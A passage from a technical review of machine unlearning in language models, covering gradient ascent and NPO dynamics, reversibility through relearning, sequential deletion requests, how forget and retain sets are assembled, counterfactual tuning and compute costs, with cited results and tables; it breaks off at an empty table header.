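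*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that methods which train on the unwanted answers also distort the probabilities of those words in unrelated contexts. A model that has unlearned Carmen Montenegro's genre might avoid the word "historical" when describing a building. The paper's own method never trains on the unwanted answer. It samples several answers from the model for each forget-set question, selects one using a scoring rule that favours answers different from the original, and fine-tunes the model on it. On *TOFU*, with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, this preserved more of the models' other abilities than gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO did for the same amount of forgetting. Some collateral damage therefore comes from the choice of objective and is avoidable. However, the method aims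 only to remove information from a model's outputs.

### Why gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent speeds up as it succeeds, whereas ordinary training slows down. In a simple classifier with input $x$, the gradient for the correct class's weights has size $(1-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. Ordinary training raises $p$, which shrinks the gradient toward zero, but gradient ascent follows the same gradient in the opposite direction and lowers $p$. As $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the factor $1-p$ grows from 0.05 to 0.95, and it stays near 1 however improbable the answer becomes. Nothing in the objective ends the process, because gradient ascent minimizes $\log p$, which has no lower bound.

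Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw this in Llama-2-7B on *TOFU*. When they used gradient ascent to make the model forget two authors, it came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step, after which both forget quality and general ability declined drastically. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

NPO's gradient weight slows this runaway. With $\beta=1$, an answer at one tenth of its original probability gets the weight

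$$W=\frac{2\times0.1}{0.1+1}\approx0.18.$$

To see what this does over time, let $s$ be the fall in an answer's log-probability, and suppose that each step of gradient ascent adds $c$ to it. An NPO step adds $cW$. Once the answer is improbable, $W\approx2e^{-\beta s}$, so after $t$ steps

$$s\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+2\beta ct).$$

With $\beta=c=1$, a hundred steps lower the log-probability by 100 under gradient ascent and by about 5.3 under NPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples. The weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to $t$ under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to $\log t$ under NPO.

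The damping makes a large practical difference. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that stayed statistically close to the retrained reference while keeping most of the model's general ability. It could forget half of the authors with a retain weight of 5, and 90% with a weight of 12. Its wrong answers were also fluent, whereas models unlearned by gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write gibberish.

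### Where NPO still fails

NPO delays the damage without ruling it out, because a logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit. On the news articles and novels in *MUSE*, Lee and colleagues found that NPO removed the unwanted text effectively but sharply reduced performance on the material the model was meant to retain.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the trouble to NPO's comparison with the original model. If one answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.01, both get the weight $W = 0.18$ when they have fallen to a tenth of their starting values, although the first is still ninety times as likely. NPO therefore directs too much of its updating at answers that the model had barely memorised and too little at those it had memorised firmly. $W$ also starts at 1, so the earliest steps are as large as those of gradient ascent. SimNPO drops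 the comparison and adjusts for the length of the answer. On *TOFU* it came closer than NPO to the retrained reference, especially for firmly memorised answers.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues also trained models for slightly longer than the recommended time and tested them at five points during training. They measured how many lost answers their prompts could restore and how often the model wrote irrelevant or meaningless text. When they used NPO with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retained data, the knowledge was easy to recover at first, and the model was badly damaged by the end. RMU was less prone to collapse, but the recovery rate hardly fell. The researchers conclude that current methods either leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model. This is probably too strong, because the hardened updates in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*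 resisted recovery with almost no loss on MMLU.

### Damage that fine-tuning can repair

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by its catastrophicity, meaning how much it harms what the model should keep, and its reversibility, meaning whether brief fine-tuning restores the forgotten content. Let $E_0(T)$, $E_u(T)$ and $E_l(T)$ be the accuracies of the original, unlearned and relearned models on a test $T$, and define

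$$\Delta_u(T)=E_0(T)-E_u(T),\qquad \Delta_l(T)=E_0(T)-E_l(T).$$

Unlearning is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if it is close to zero on the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_l$ is close to zero on the forget set. Xu and colleagues set no exact thresholds, which they think would depend on the method and the task. The two properties give four regimes:

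| | Other abilities survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores the content | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Relearning fails | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) | Irreversible, catastrophic |

The main experiments made Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and program code, and Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. The methods were gradient ascent, alone and with two kinds of retain term; NPO, with and without a retain term; and training on random labels. Learning rates ran from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$, and each model received either one unlearning request or a sequence of 6 to 100. The relearning data were as large as the forget set and came from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text.

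The model usually still worked after a single unlearning request. Gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 58.2–65.4%, depending on the learning rate, and relearning often restored it to about 77%. Xu and colleagues report a 2–5% drop on the retain set, but this understates the harm from gradient ascent, which caused a drop of 11.5 to 16 percentage points.

Sequences of unlearning requests did far more damage. The table shows Yi-6B's percentage accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning on all the forget sets together. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

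| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forget set | Retain set | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 12.3 → 39.9 |
| Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 39.9 |
| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 6 | 36.3 → 70.5 | 36.1 → 58.7 | 5.8 → 18.4 |
| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
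| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 6 | 71.6 → 71.2 | 59.4 → 59.4 | 24.7 → 2.0 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 | 1.0 → 0.6 |

At the two lower rates, the collapse under gradient ascent was almost entirely repairable. The arithmetic scores are the best evidence. The model could hardly have learned school arithmetic from abstracts and code alone, so the ability must have survived in its weights while it was scoring zero.

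The recovery on the forget set is harder to interpret. Much of the accuracy on abstracts and code comes from general knowledge of English and programming, which a model that had never seen those documents would also have. Xu and colleagues did not compare the results with a model retrained without those documents, so the scores do not show that the model recovered what it had learned from them. Relearning also gave the model extra training on the same texts, so scores above the original are not a sign that unlearning improved it, contrary to what Xu and colleagues suggest.

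At the highest rate, processing a hundred unlearning requests with gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that brief fine-tuning could not restore it. In some runs, though, the fine-tuning itself did harm. After six requests with NPO at the same rate, it lowered the arithmetic score from 24.7% to 2.0%. Some of the lasting loss may therefore come from the fine-tuning, and a longer or gentler round might work better.

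Xu and colleagues explain the difference by how changes combine across layers. A small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its internal processing intact. Larger changes in many layers compound. If each of 32 layers amplified its input by an extra 1%, the output would grow by about 37%, and with an extra 10% it would grow about twentyfold. Real errors partly cancel, but this illustrates why a tenfold increase in the learning rate can do much more than ten times the damage.

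Whether the damage can be repaired also depends on the model and the material. Damage from a hundred unlearning requests at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ was repairable on Yi-6B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same number of requests at that rate reduced mathematics scores to nearly zero under gradient ascent, NPO and random labels, and relearning restored nothing. The forget set for Qwen consisted of mathematics, so some of this loss is close to the intended effect. After six requests of gradient ascent at the same rate, relearning raised Qwen's GSM8K score from zero to 77.8%, nearly the original 80.1%.

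Neither prompting nor quantization could repair a collapsed model. After gradient ascent had reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero, paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, worked examples and 4-bit quantization raised it to at most 0.03%, while relearning raised it to 78.2%. A chatbot user can't extract the forgotten information from such a model, but the model is also useless to them. Anyone with the weights can restore it through relearning.

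### Predicting whether damage will last

Zero accuracy before relearning doesn't show whether a model can be repaired, so Xu and colleagues also measured how far the main direction of variation in each layer's activations had turned and how far the average activation had moved. They also checked whether texts that had produced similar activations still did, and how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each weight. The mean PCA distance is how far the average activation moved along the original model's two main directions of variation, averaged over all layers.

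After gradient ascent on Yi-6B for a hundred unlearning requests, the distance was 11.5 at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and fell to 1.4 after relearning. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it was 133 and fell only to 105. These figures are averages over four runs with the requests in different orders. The distance therefore distinguishes the two models before relearning, even though their accuracies are similarly low.

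However, similar distances can have different outcomes in different models. In another run, Yi-6B reached a distance of 31.7 and recovered completely, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.9 and did not recover at all. With NPO, the Llama model's distance was only 1.26, yet relearning raised its accuracy on the forget set to just 43.6%. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each model and method by deliberately ruining a few copies.

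### One case of seemingly irreversible, targeted forgetting

None of Xu and colleagues' main experiments permanently removed the content while preserving other abilities. They came closest by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the weights estimated to be most influential. After 50 unlearning requests at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, Yi-6B scored 37.8% on the forget set and 55.9% on the retain set. Relearning on half of the retain set raised these scores only to 46.9% and 58.3%. At a higher learning rate, forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

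The word "seemingly" matters because the researchers never tried relearning on the forget set itself. In a certainly reversible gradient-ascent run, a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy from zero to 67.3%, while a tenth of the retain set raised it to only 0.05% and three tenths to 11.2%. If they had tested that run with only a tenth of the retain set, it would have looked irreversible too. The amount of data does not explain everything, since a full-sized set of unrelated text raised accuracy to 65.7% in that run but hardly helped after WAGLE, although the learning rates differed. The damage was also not negligible, at 10 to 14 percentage points on Yi-6B's retain set.

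### Requests that arrive one after another

Developers cannot always collect deletion requests and process them together. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who request deletion under the GDPR 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to comply with each request, so it must finish the first before the second arrives. They concluded from tests on *MUSE* that existing methods could not handle such successive requests. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), one removal by gradient ascent had little effect on Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell rapidly within 25 successive requests.

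Later requests may do more harm than earlier ones. Wuerkaixi, Wang and others compared sequential unlearning with unlearning each set separately from the original model, in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. At the same level of forgetting, sequential unlearning damaged general ability more, and the gap grew. They call this cascading degradation. An earlier update may already have weakened some of the material in the next request, so a further update of the same strength is too strong. Their method, ALKN, reduces the strength where earlier requests have already acted and tries to make each request change different weights.

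Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, think that separating the weights is not enough, because every input passes through the whole network. They instead restrict what each update can do. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, so an update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,x=0$ leaves the layer's response to $x$ unchanged. After each request, they store the main directions $V$ of the inputs that the forget set produces at every layer. Before each later step, they replace the gradient $G$ with

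$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

If the only stored direction is $(1,0)$ and a row of the gradient is $(3,4)$, the row becomes $(0,4)$, which does not change the output for the input $(1,0)$. Later updates then neither restore the earlier content nor suppress it further.

The test used a Llama model with three billion parameters and five requests, each to forget two *TOFU* authors. The table gives model utility and how much of the answers it was meant to forget the model still reproduced exactly at the end. For the original model, these values were 0.667 and 0.99.

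| Method | Utility after 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | Exact reproduction after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.380 | 0.224 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent + projection | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.566 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.456 | 0.52 |
| NPO + projection | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.554 | 0.66 |
| SimNPO + projection | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.71 |
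| "I don't know" training | 0.634 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.55 |
| "I don't know" + projection | 0.635 | 0.562 | 0.477 | 0.67 |
| ALKN | 0.436 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.17 |

NPO lost almost a third of the original utility after five requests, despite its damping. ALKN collapsed even though it was built for sequences, but a rival team chose its settings. Projection slowed the decline for every method. Models also reproduced more of the answers with projection, but part of that difference is misleading because a model that produces gibberish will reproduce very little of any answer.

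Projection also uses up the directions available in each layer. Each request can reserve up to 256 of them, so a layer with 2,048 inputs would have none left after eight requests that each reserved the maximum. Belieni and colleagues ran each sequence only once and did not test relearning.

Some methods have reportedly avoided a steep decline over repeated deletions. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that its method preserved general ability and earlier forgetting through three successive deletions, including in one series that removed Harry Potter characters. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a better balance than competing methods over successive *TOFU* requests. These sequences are short compared with the hundred requests that Xu and colleagues ran. Stability over many requests also means little unless the updates cause some forgetting. In Xu and colleagues'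 test, NPO at the lowest learning rate kept almost all of Yi-6B's ability, but accuracy on the forget set barely fell, from 78.9% to 78.3%.

### When a saved copy can undo the damage

A developer can easily undo a single update by loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier weights, which recovers every lost ability exactly. Rollback is even easier with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay frozen, because removing it restores the original model. Rollback works even for the runs that Xu and colleagues call irreversible, because they use the term for damage that brief fine-tuning doesn't repair.

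The weakness of an adapter is that the frozen weights still contain everything the user wanted removed. Belieni and colleagues tested O³, which applies a shared adapter when a detector classifies a question as similar to the forget data. In the *TOFU* test above, O³ kept a utility of 0.639 after five requests but still reproduced 91% of the answers it was supposed to forget exactly as they were. They suspect that the detector missed many of the relevant questions, so the original model answered them.

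Rolling back an unlearning update takes more work once later requests have been applied to the damaged model. Suppose a developer handles ten requests, then discovers that the third ruined the model's Portuguese. Restoring the checkpoint from before the third request also brings back the data that requests three to ten removed, so the developer has to process all eight again. Subtracting only the third update would not give the same result, because the later updates started from weights it had changed. Repeating the requests also requires their forget sets, which Belieni and colleagues assume are no longer available. For example, a company that has deleted someone's emails as promised cannot use them to repeat the unlearning.

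Processing requests in batches would reduce the number of updates and checkpoints. *ICCU* (2026) assumes periodic rounds because updating a model for every request is impractical. But if one request in a round causes the damage, rolling back the round also undoes the other removals.

Developers may well discover damage late, because standard tests cover few abilities. Without a suitable checkpoint to return to, they can try to repair the model by fine-tuning it on permitted data, but this can also undo the forgetting. In the reversible run on Yi-6B, relearning on a full-sized set of retained text raised accuracy on the forget set from zero to 75.9%. Part of that gain must come from general language ability, but earlier relearning tests showed that harmless text can also restore specific facts.

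After a company releases a model's weights, it can roll back only its own copy. It can publish a repaired version, but people who downloaded the damaged one may keep using it. If the company also released the model before unlearning, anyone who kept that version can get the deleted material without a relearning attack.

Whether the company may keep a checkpoint depends on why it unlearned the material. A developer who wants to withhold dangerous knowledge from the public can store the old weights securely. A person who has asked a company to erase their data has less reason to accept that. The Munich court reasoned that a model can contain a copy of the lyrics it has memorised, and by that reasoning a stored checkpoint would presumably contain one too. The company could delete the checkpoint after testing the new model, but it could then no longer roll back to undo any damage the tests had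 missed.

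## Why the forget set and the retain set are hard to assemble

A weight update needs examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Benchmarks such as *TOFU* supply both, but someone who asks a developer to delete something usually names only a person, a book or a dangerous topic, and the developer has to find the examples. Many teams that adapt or run a model don't have its training data to search. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that nobody can list in advance everything a model knows about a person.

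### A request to forget one private person

Suppose Ilse Brandt, a fictional physiotherapist in Graz, asks a developer to make its model forget everything about her. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, this is a request for unlearning, because untraining would cover only the documents somebody listed.

If the developer has the training data, it can start by searching for Ilse Brandt's name. The search will return pages about other women with the same name and miss pages that misspell it, use her maiden name or mention only "the volleyball club's physiotherapist". The developer then has to collect each fact in different wordings and languages, because a club newsletter, a court record and an old forum post may all give her address. Finally, it has to find text that implies a fact without stating it. If her sister's wedding announcement names their home village, a model can infer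 where Ilse Brandt grew up. Deleting the announcement would also remove facts about the sister, who hasn't asked for their removal.

*Opt-Out* (2024) argues that isolating the data about one person would be extremely hard even for a team that had the whole pretraining corpus. Its dataset, ELUDe, instead draws on Wikipedia, which rarely has pages about private people. ELUDe has 15,651 examples to forget, covering 20 well-known subjects with nearly 800 each, and 90,954 examples to retain.

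### Asking the model what it knows

A developer without the training data can build a forget set by questioning the model. Ma and colleagues had a model write questions about a person, answer them and check its answers repeatedly, and they kept only the pairs it consistently confirmed. They used a Llama-2-7B model trained on the fictional authors in *TOFU*, so they could compare the 20 resulting pairs with the 20 it had been taught. After unlearning by NPO with a retain term, forget quality was 0.53 with the true pairs and 0.09 with the model's own. The original model scored 0.03, so unlearning with the model's own pairs achieved little.

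These questions covered too few of the facts. Ma and colleagues measured coverage by how closely the self-written pairs matched the true ones in meaning. Ten pairs took one round of questioning and reached a coverage of 0.21, while 40 pairs took about 36 rounds and reached only 0.41. Larger sets improved forgetting but damaged general ability more with four of the five methods. Replacing some pairs in a 20-pair set with true ones usually improved forgetting without extra damage.

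*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) describes more systematic prompts that raised coverage to nearly 90% by asking about one relation at a time, such as whom Harry Potter defeated. Unlearning with less systematic prompts also reduced accuracy on the target to zero, but the model kept more of its other knowledge with the fuller set.

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with only a person's name or a short description. Their program, MAGE, prompts the model about the person ten times and keeps the names and events that recur. It then prompts the model about how each of these relates to the person, and turns the resulting network of associations into questions whose answer is the person's name. MAGE recovered the birthplace, birth year, genre, awards and books in the true *TOFU* profiles, but missed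 gender and the parents' occupations.

They also tested MAGE on eight of the 200 famous people in the RWKU benchmark. NPO with MAGE's forget set lowered a Llama-2-7B model's score on questions about these people from 0.68 to 0.33. The Wikipedia-based ELUDe set lowered it to 0.37, and the self-questioning method of Ma and colleagues didn't lower it. However, MAGE also lowered the score on closely related knowledge, which the model was meant to keep, from 0.69 to 0.40.

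Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of correct question-answer pairs in MAGE's forget set from 0% to 100%, and the results of gradient ascent hardly changed. They suggest that matching the model's memorised patterns matters more than accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the update mostly suppresses the person's name. Every answer is that name, so gradient ascent would lower its probability whether the question is true or false.

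### One fact in several forms

Even a complete list of facts may be inadequate if it states each fact in only one form. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models forget the 200 people in RWKU and then tested the same knowledge with an ordinary question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question and a question the model had to answer letter by letter. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B, relative to its original value.

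| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Preference for refusals | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

Refusal training used question-and-answer pairs and worked best on ordinary questions. It also lowered the probability of correct answers to ordinary questions about other subjects by 48%, so the model had partly learned to refuse that form of question. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text and did about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. They did much worse when the answer was an option letter or a string of single characters, because training had never penalised those tokens.

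The multiple-choice figures understate the forgetting, because random guesses are sometimes correct. If the questions have four options, complete forgetting would lower the probability of a correct answer from 71% to 25%, a relative fall of 65%. Gradient ascent achieved just under a third of that fall, and refusal training less than a tenth.

A developer could add more forms to the forget set. Rephrasing the questions before unlearning made forgotten names harder to restore in experiments by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, but nobody can write out every form a user might try. Concept redirection, which Ye, Zhang and Wu propose, avoids listing facts. It records the model's activations on five sentences that contain the person's name, then changes one weight matrix so that "Stephen King" produces roughly the same activation as, say, "Donald Trump". On Llama-3-8B it did best on all four forms and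 lowered the probability of retained answers by at most 8%. However, much of the knowledge tested by multiple-choice questions survived, and the altered model may give facts about Trump when asked about King.

### How small or artificial a forget set can be

For a broad subject, a developer may not need experts to choose the texts. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compared textbook-style passages written by a language model with the expert-chosen biosecurity and cybersecurity texts for WMDP. The synthetic passages worked better than a plain list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini and better than automatically filtered text. They came close to the expert sets and sometimes surpassed them.

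The forget set can also be much smaller than those in current benchmarks. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned WMDP's biosecurity material from Zephyr-7B with a random 5% of the forget set. With RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 28.0%, compared with 30.5% for the full set, and MMLU accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 57.5%. Results were similar with NPO, and on the news articles and novels in *MUSE*. More elaborate ways of choosing the subset worked little or no better than random choice.

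RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with 1% of the data it needed more than 70 passes to forget as much. It still processed more than 70% as many examples, counting repeats, as in one pass through the full set, so a small set mainly saves the work of collecting data.

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They had another model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and trained on those words alone for 300 passes, which reproduced most of the forgetting. They also expect the effect to shrink if the examples are independent of one another, which would reconcile their result with Ma and colleagues' finding that coverage is important. Papers on viruses repeat the same terms, so a few papers can represent many, but Ilse Brandt's employer can't be inferred from her address. Using small sets also carries some risk. When Pal and colleagues later fine-tuned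 the unlearned models on 600 school arithmetic problems, the biosecurity knowledge returned faster and more fully in those unlearned with small subsets.

### What the retain set has to protect

Developers who choose a sample of retain data have to guess where the update will do damage. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) distinguish three kinds of knowledge that neighbour the target of unlearning. If the target is Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence, then facts about Florence are direct neighbours and facts about other Italian Renaissance historians are indirect neighbours. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour because it has the same form as a question about Varchi. They add that the field has no standard procedure for building either the forget set or the retain set.

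Syntactic neighbours, which are questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set, may need the most protection. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that they lost the most accuracy. Using them as retain data protected them and preserved other kinds of knowledge at least as well as other choices of retain data did. This fits the earlier finding that gradient ascent repeatedly penalises the wording that answers share.

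It also matters how close the retain set is in subject to the forget set, though the measured effect can be small. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their questions about neighbouring people with ordinary Wikipedia text, the score on related knowledge fell from 0.58 to 0.56 under gradient difference. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that examples typical of the retain set as a whole may preserve broad ability, but don't necessarily help the model separate what it should forget from similar material it should keep.

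A generic retain set can look adequate on a general test that misses changes in knowledge close to the forgotten material. *RA²* (2026) compared retain sets of 25 to 500 passages from WikiText, with the same number of training presentations each time. MMLU accuracy was 56.0% with 25 passages and 56.6% with 500. With 25 passages instead of 500, one measure of knowledge close to the forgotten material was higher (51.8% against 41.8%) and another was lower (48.4% against 56.3%).

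Bushipaka and colleagues compared direct and indirect neighbours as retain sets for 20 little-known people, who resemble Ilse Brandt more than RWKU's celebrities do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 98 questions about these people and on the material to keep, then unlearned the 98 questions with different retain sets. Gradient difference and NPO forgot more with direct neighbours, while a preference method that teaches refusals forgot more with indirect ones. Indirect neighbours consistently preserved more of the model's performance on a mixed test set. With gradient difference and direct neighbours, the related knowledge that should have been kept scored below 0.20 for ten of the people, compared with 0.73 overall before unlearning.

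The two retain sets also differed in size. The program repeated the forget questions until it had used every retain question, so each forget question appeared about seven times per pass with direct neighbours and fifteen times with indirect ones. The type of neighbour may therefore not explain the whole difference. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend a diverse retain set, but their equal mixture of direct and indirect neighbours did not do better overall. It did improve retention with the preference methods.

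How the program pairs the two sets also matters. Many experiments use one retain example for each forget example, which here produced little forgetting in four passes. Pairing each person's questions only with that person's neighbours worked better, but someone must decide which retained facts belong to whom. Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may not have such clear boundaries.

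### Updating without retain data

Some methods use no retain set. Plain gradient ascent is one, but it can destroy the model. Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* that methods with retain data or a reference model still have trouble balancing forgetting against general ability. They propose a loss that uses only the forget set.

Another approach is to make the update more selective. In a LessWrong discussion under *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a researcher describes an update that lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% without any retain training and raised the loss on general web text only very slightly. The researcher usually stops unlearning once the disruption reaches a small threshold.

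That procedure still needs retained text to measure the disruption. Concept redirection also needs it, using 100,000 Wikipedia entries once per model to identify which activations to leave alone. These methods avoid training on retained examples, but they can't correct damage to a neighbouring subject during the update, and a measurement on general web text may not detect that damage.

### Made-up answers as a third kind of data

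Counterfactual tuning trains the model to answer with invented facts, for example that Stephen King was born in Beijing. The approach is attractive because a method that trains on alternative answers had one of the highest depth scores when measured by activation patching.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared training on invented answers with other unlearning methods, using the 200 people in RWKU. They define retain cost as the fall in accuracy on retained questions divided by the fall on forgotten ones. In Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 0.128 on retained questions and 0.455 on forgotten ones, giving a retain cost of 0.28. They also tested the models on HaluEval, a benchmark for fabricated information, where a higher score means fewer fabrications. The last three methods in the table train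 on invented answers.

| Method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| Alternate preference optimization | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4% | 56.6% |
| Preference for invented answers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9% | 33.5% |
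| Plain counterfactual tuning | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2% | 70.6% |

Plain counterfactual tuning destroyed more retained knowledge than targeted knowledge. All three methods also made the models fabricate more about unrelated matters, presumably because they reward false statements. (The high score for refusal training on Llama may only reflect a tendency to refuse.)

Part of the problem is that the invented facts contradict one another. One passage may place King's birth in Beijing and another in London, so training on both pushes the weights in different directions. Ye, Wang and colleagues compared the gradients of passages in pairs and found conflicts in nearly half of the pairs of invented passages, but in fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

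Ye, Wang and colleagues then built a consistent set. A language model changed each person's attributes together, so that a birthplace in Beijing went with China as the country, and wrote 500 passages from the new profile. A program rejected any passage that contradicted the profile. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 0.376 when every passage was consistent, compared with 0.488 when none were and 0.509 when 90% were. They conclude that even a few contradictions undermine forgetting. The effect is less dramatic on their own measure, retain cost. These scores imply a retain cost of 0.80 with no consistent passages, 0.69 with 90% and 0.65 with all of them, so most of the reduction came with the first 90%. Even the fully consistent set had more than twice the retain cost of gradient ascent.

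Training a model on invented answers about a private person also teaches it to make false claims about someone real, such as that Ilse Brandt is a lawyer in Linz.

### Collecting personal data in order to delete them

Ilse Brandt could help by sending the developer a list of everything she wants the model to forget. That list would be a more complete record of her life than any single page in the training data, and Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could intercept it or the developer could mishandle it. The developer would also have to check her identity and confirm that the facts are about her. An attacker could submit another person's data, or a forget set that looks harmless but degrades the model's responses to prompts containing common words.

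Starting from a name reduces these risks because a short request is easier for the developer to check. But MAGE still has to extract the facts from the model, using ten queries at each step. It took about 14 steps (roughly 140 queries) for an invented author and 88 (roughly 880) for a celebrity. This leaves the developer with a file on the person, and the retain set may add facts about relatives and colleagues who made no request. If the developer deletes both sets after the update, it can't use them to test the model again.

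### Which difficulties belong to weight updates

To make a model forget Ilse Brandt by any method, a developer has to distinguish her from other people with her name and decide whether her clinic's address is a fact about her. Retraining without her data still requires finding every mention of her, and any that the search misses go back into the model. Filtering before pretraining involves similar labelling errors. An output filter doesn't need the training documents, but it needs a description of what to block, which may itself contain her personal data.

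Choosing retain examples and inventing consistent replacement answers are problems specific to weight updates. So is turning each fact into training examples that generalise to other forms of a question, although a filter also has to recognise those forms. The difficulty of getting data is therefore a reason to prefer another approach only where that approach avoids these tasks. This reason is strongest when the aim is to remove facts about individual people, because those facts are independent of one another. For a subject such as biosecurity, the forget set is already fairly easy to assemble using synthetic text and small random samples.

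## What weight-updating unlearning costs

Researchers often present fine-tuning as a way to unlearn with far less compute than retraining. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich wrote that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning (an hour on one graphics processor) had left Llama-2-7B unable to recall the Harry Potter novels, while pretraining the model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours. Figures like this cover one update with settings that already work. A developer also has to find those settings, evaluate the candidate models, repeat the work for later requests and deploy the new weights.

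Published figures differ partly because they include different parts of this work. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the update takes about six minutes per deletion request and that selecting related examples adds 26 seconds on average, but it counts evaluation separately. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) studies teams of AI agents that share one model. Its primary runs took 12.6 to 18 GPU-hours, including the time to generate and filter data and validate the result.

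### One update

In *Nullify*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made Llama-2-7B forget ten *TOFU* authors on a single NVIDIA H800, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. Including a final evaluation, gradient difference took 13.5 minutes, gradient ascent 14.5, SimNPO 27.4 and NPO 58.2. Most of the difference comes from the number of passes through the data, which was five for the first two methods, ten for SimNPO and twenty for NPO. A pass took just under three minutes with every method.

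All four methods used about 79 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning needs so much because the program stores four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each step. At two bytes per number, a model with 6.6 billion weights needs about 53 GB before the program has processed any text. The method that Zhai and colleagues propose, which does not change the weights, ran in 14 GB.

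In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) timed larger tasks on one 95 GB NVIDIA H100. The table gives training times in minutes. Their method, also called BLADE, trains only an adapter and repairs the retained knowledge before each forgetting step.

| Task | Model size | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | RMU | NPO | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
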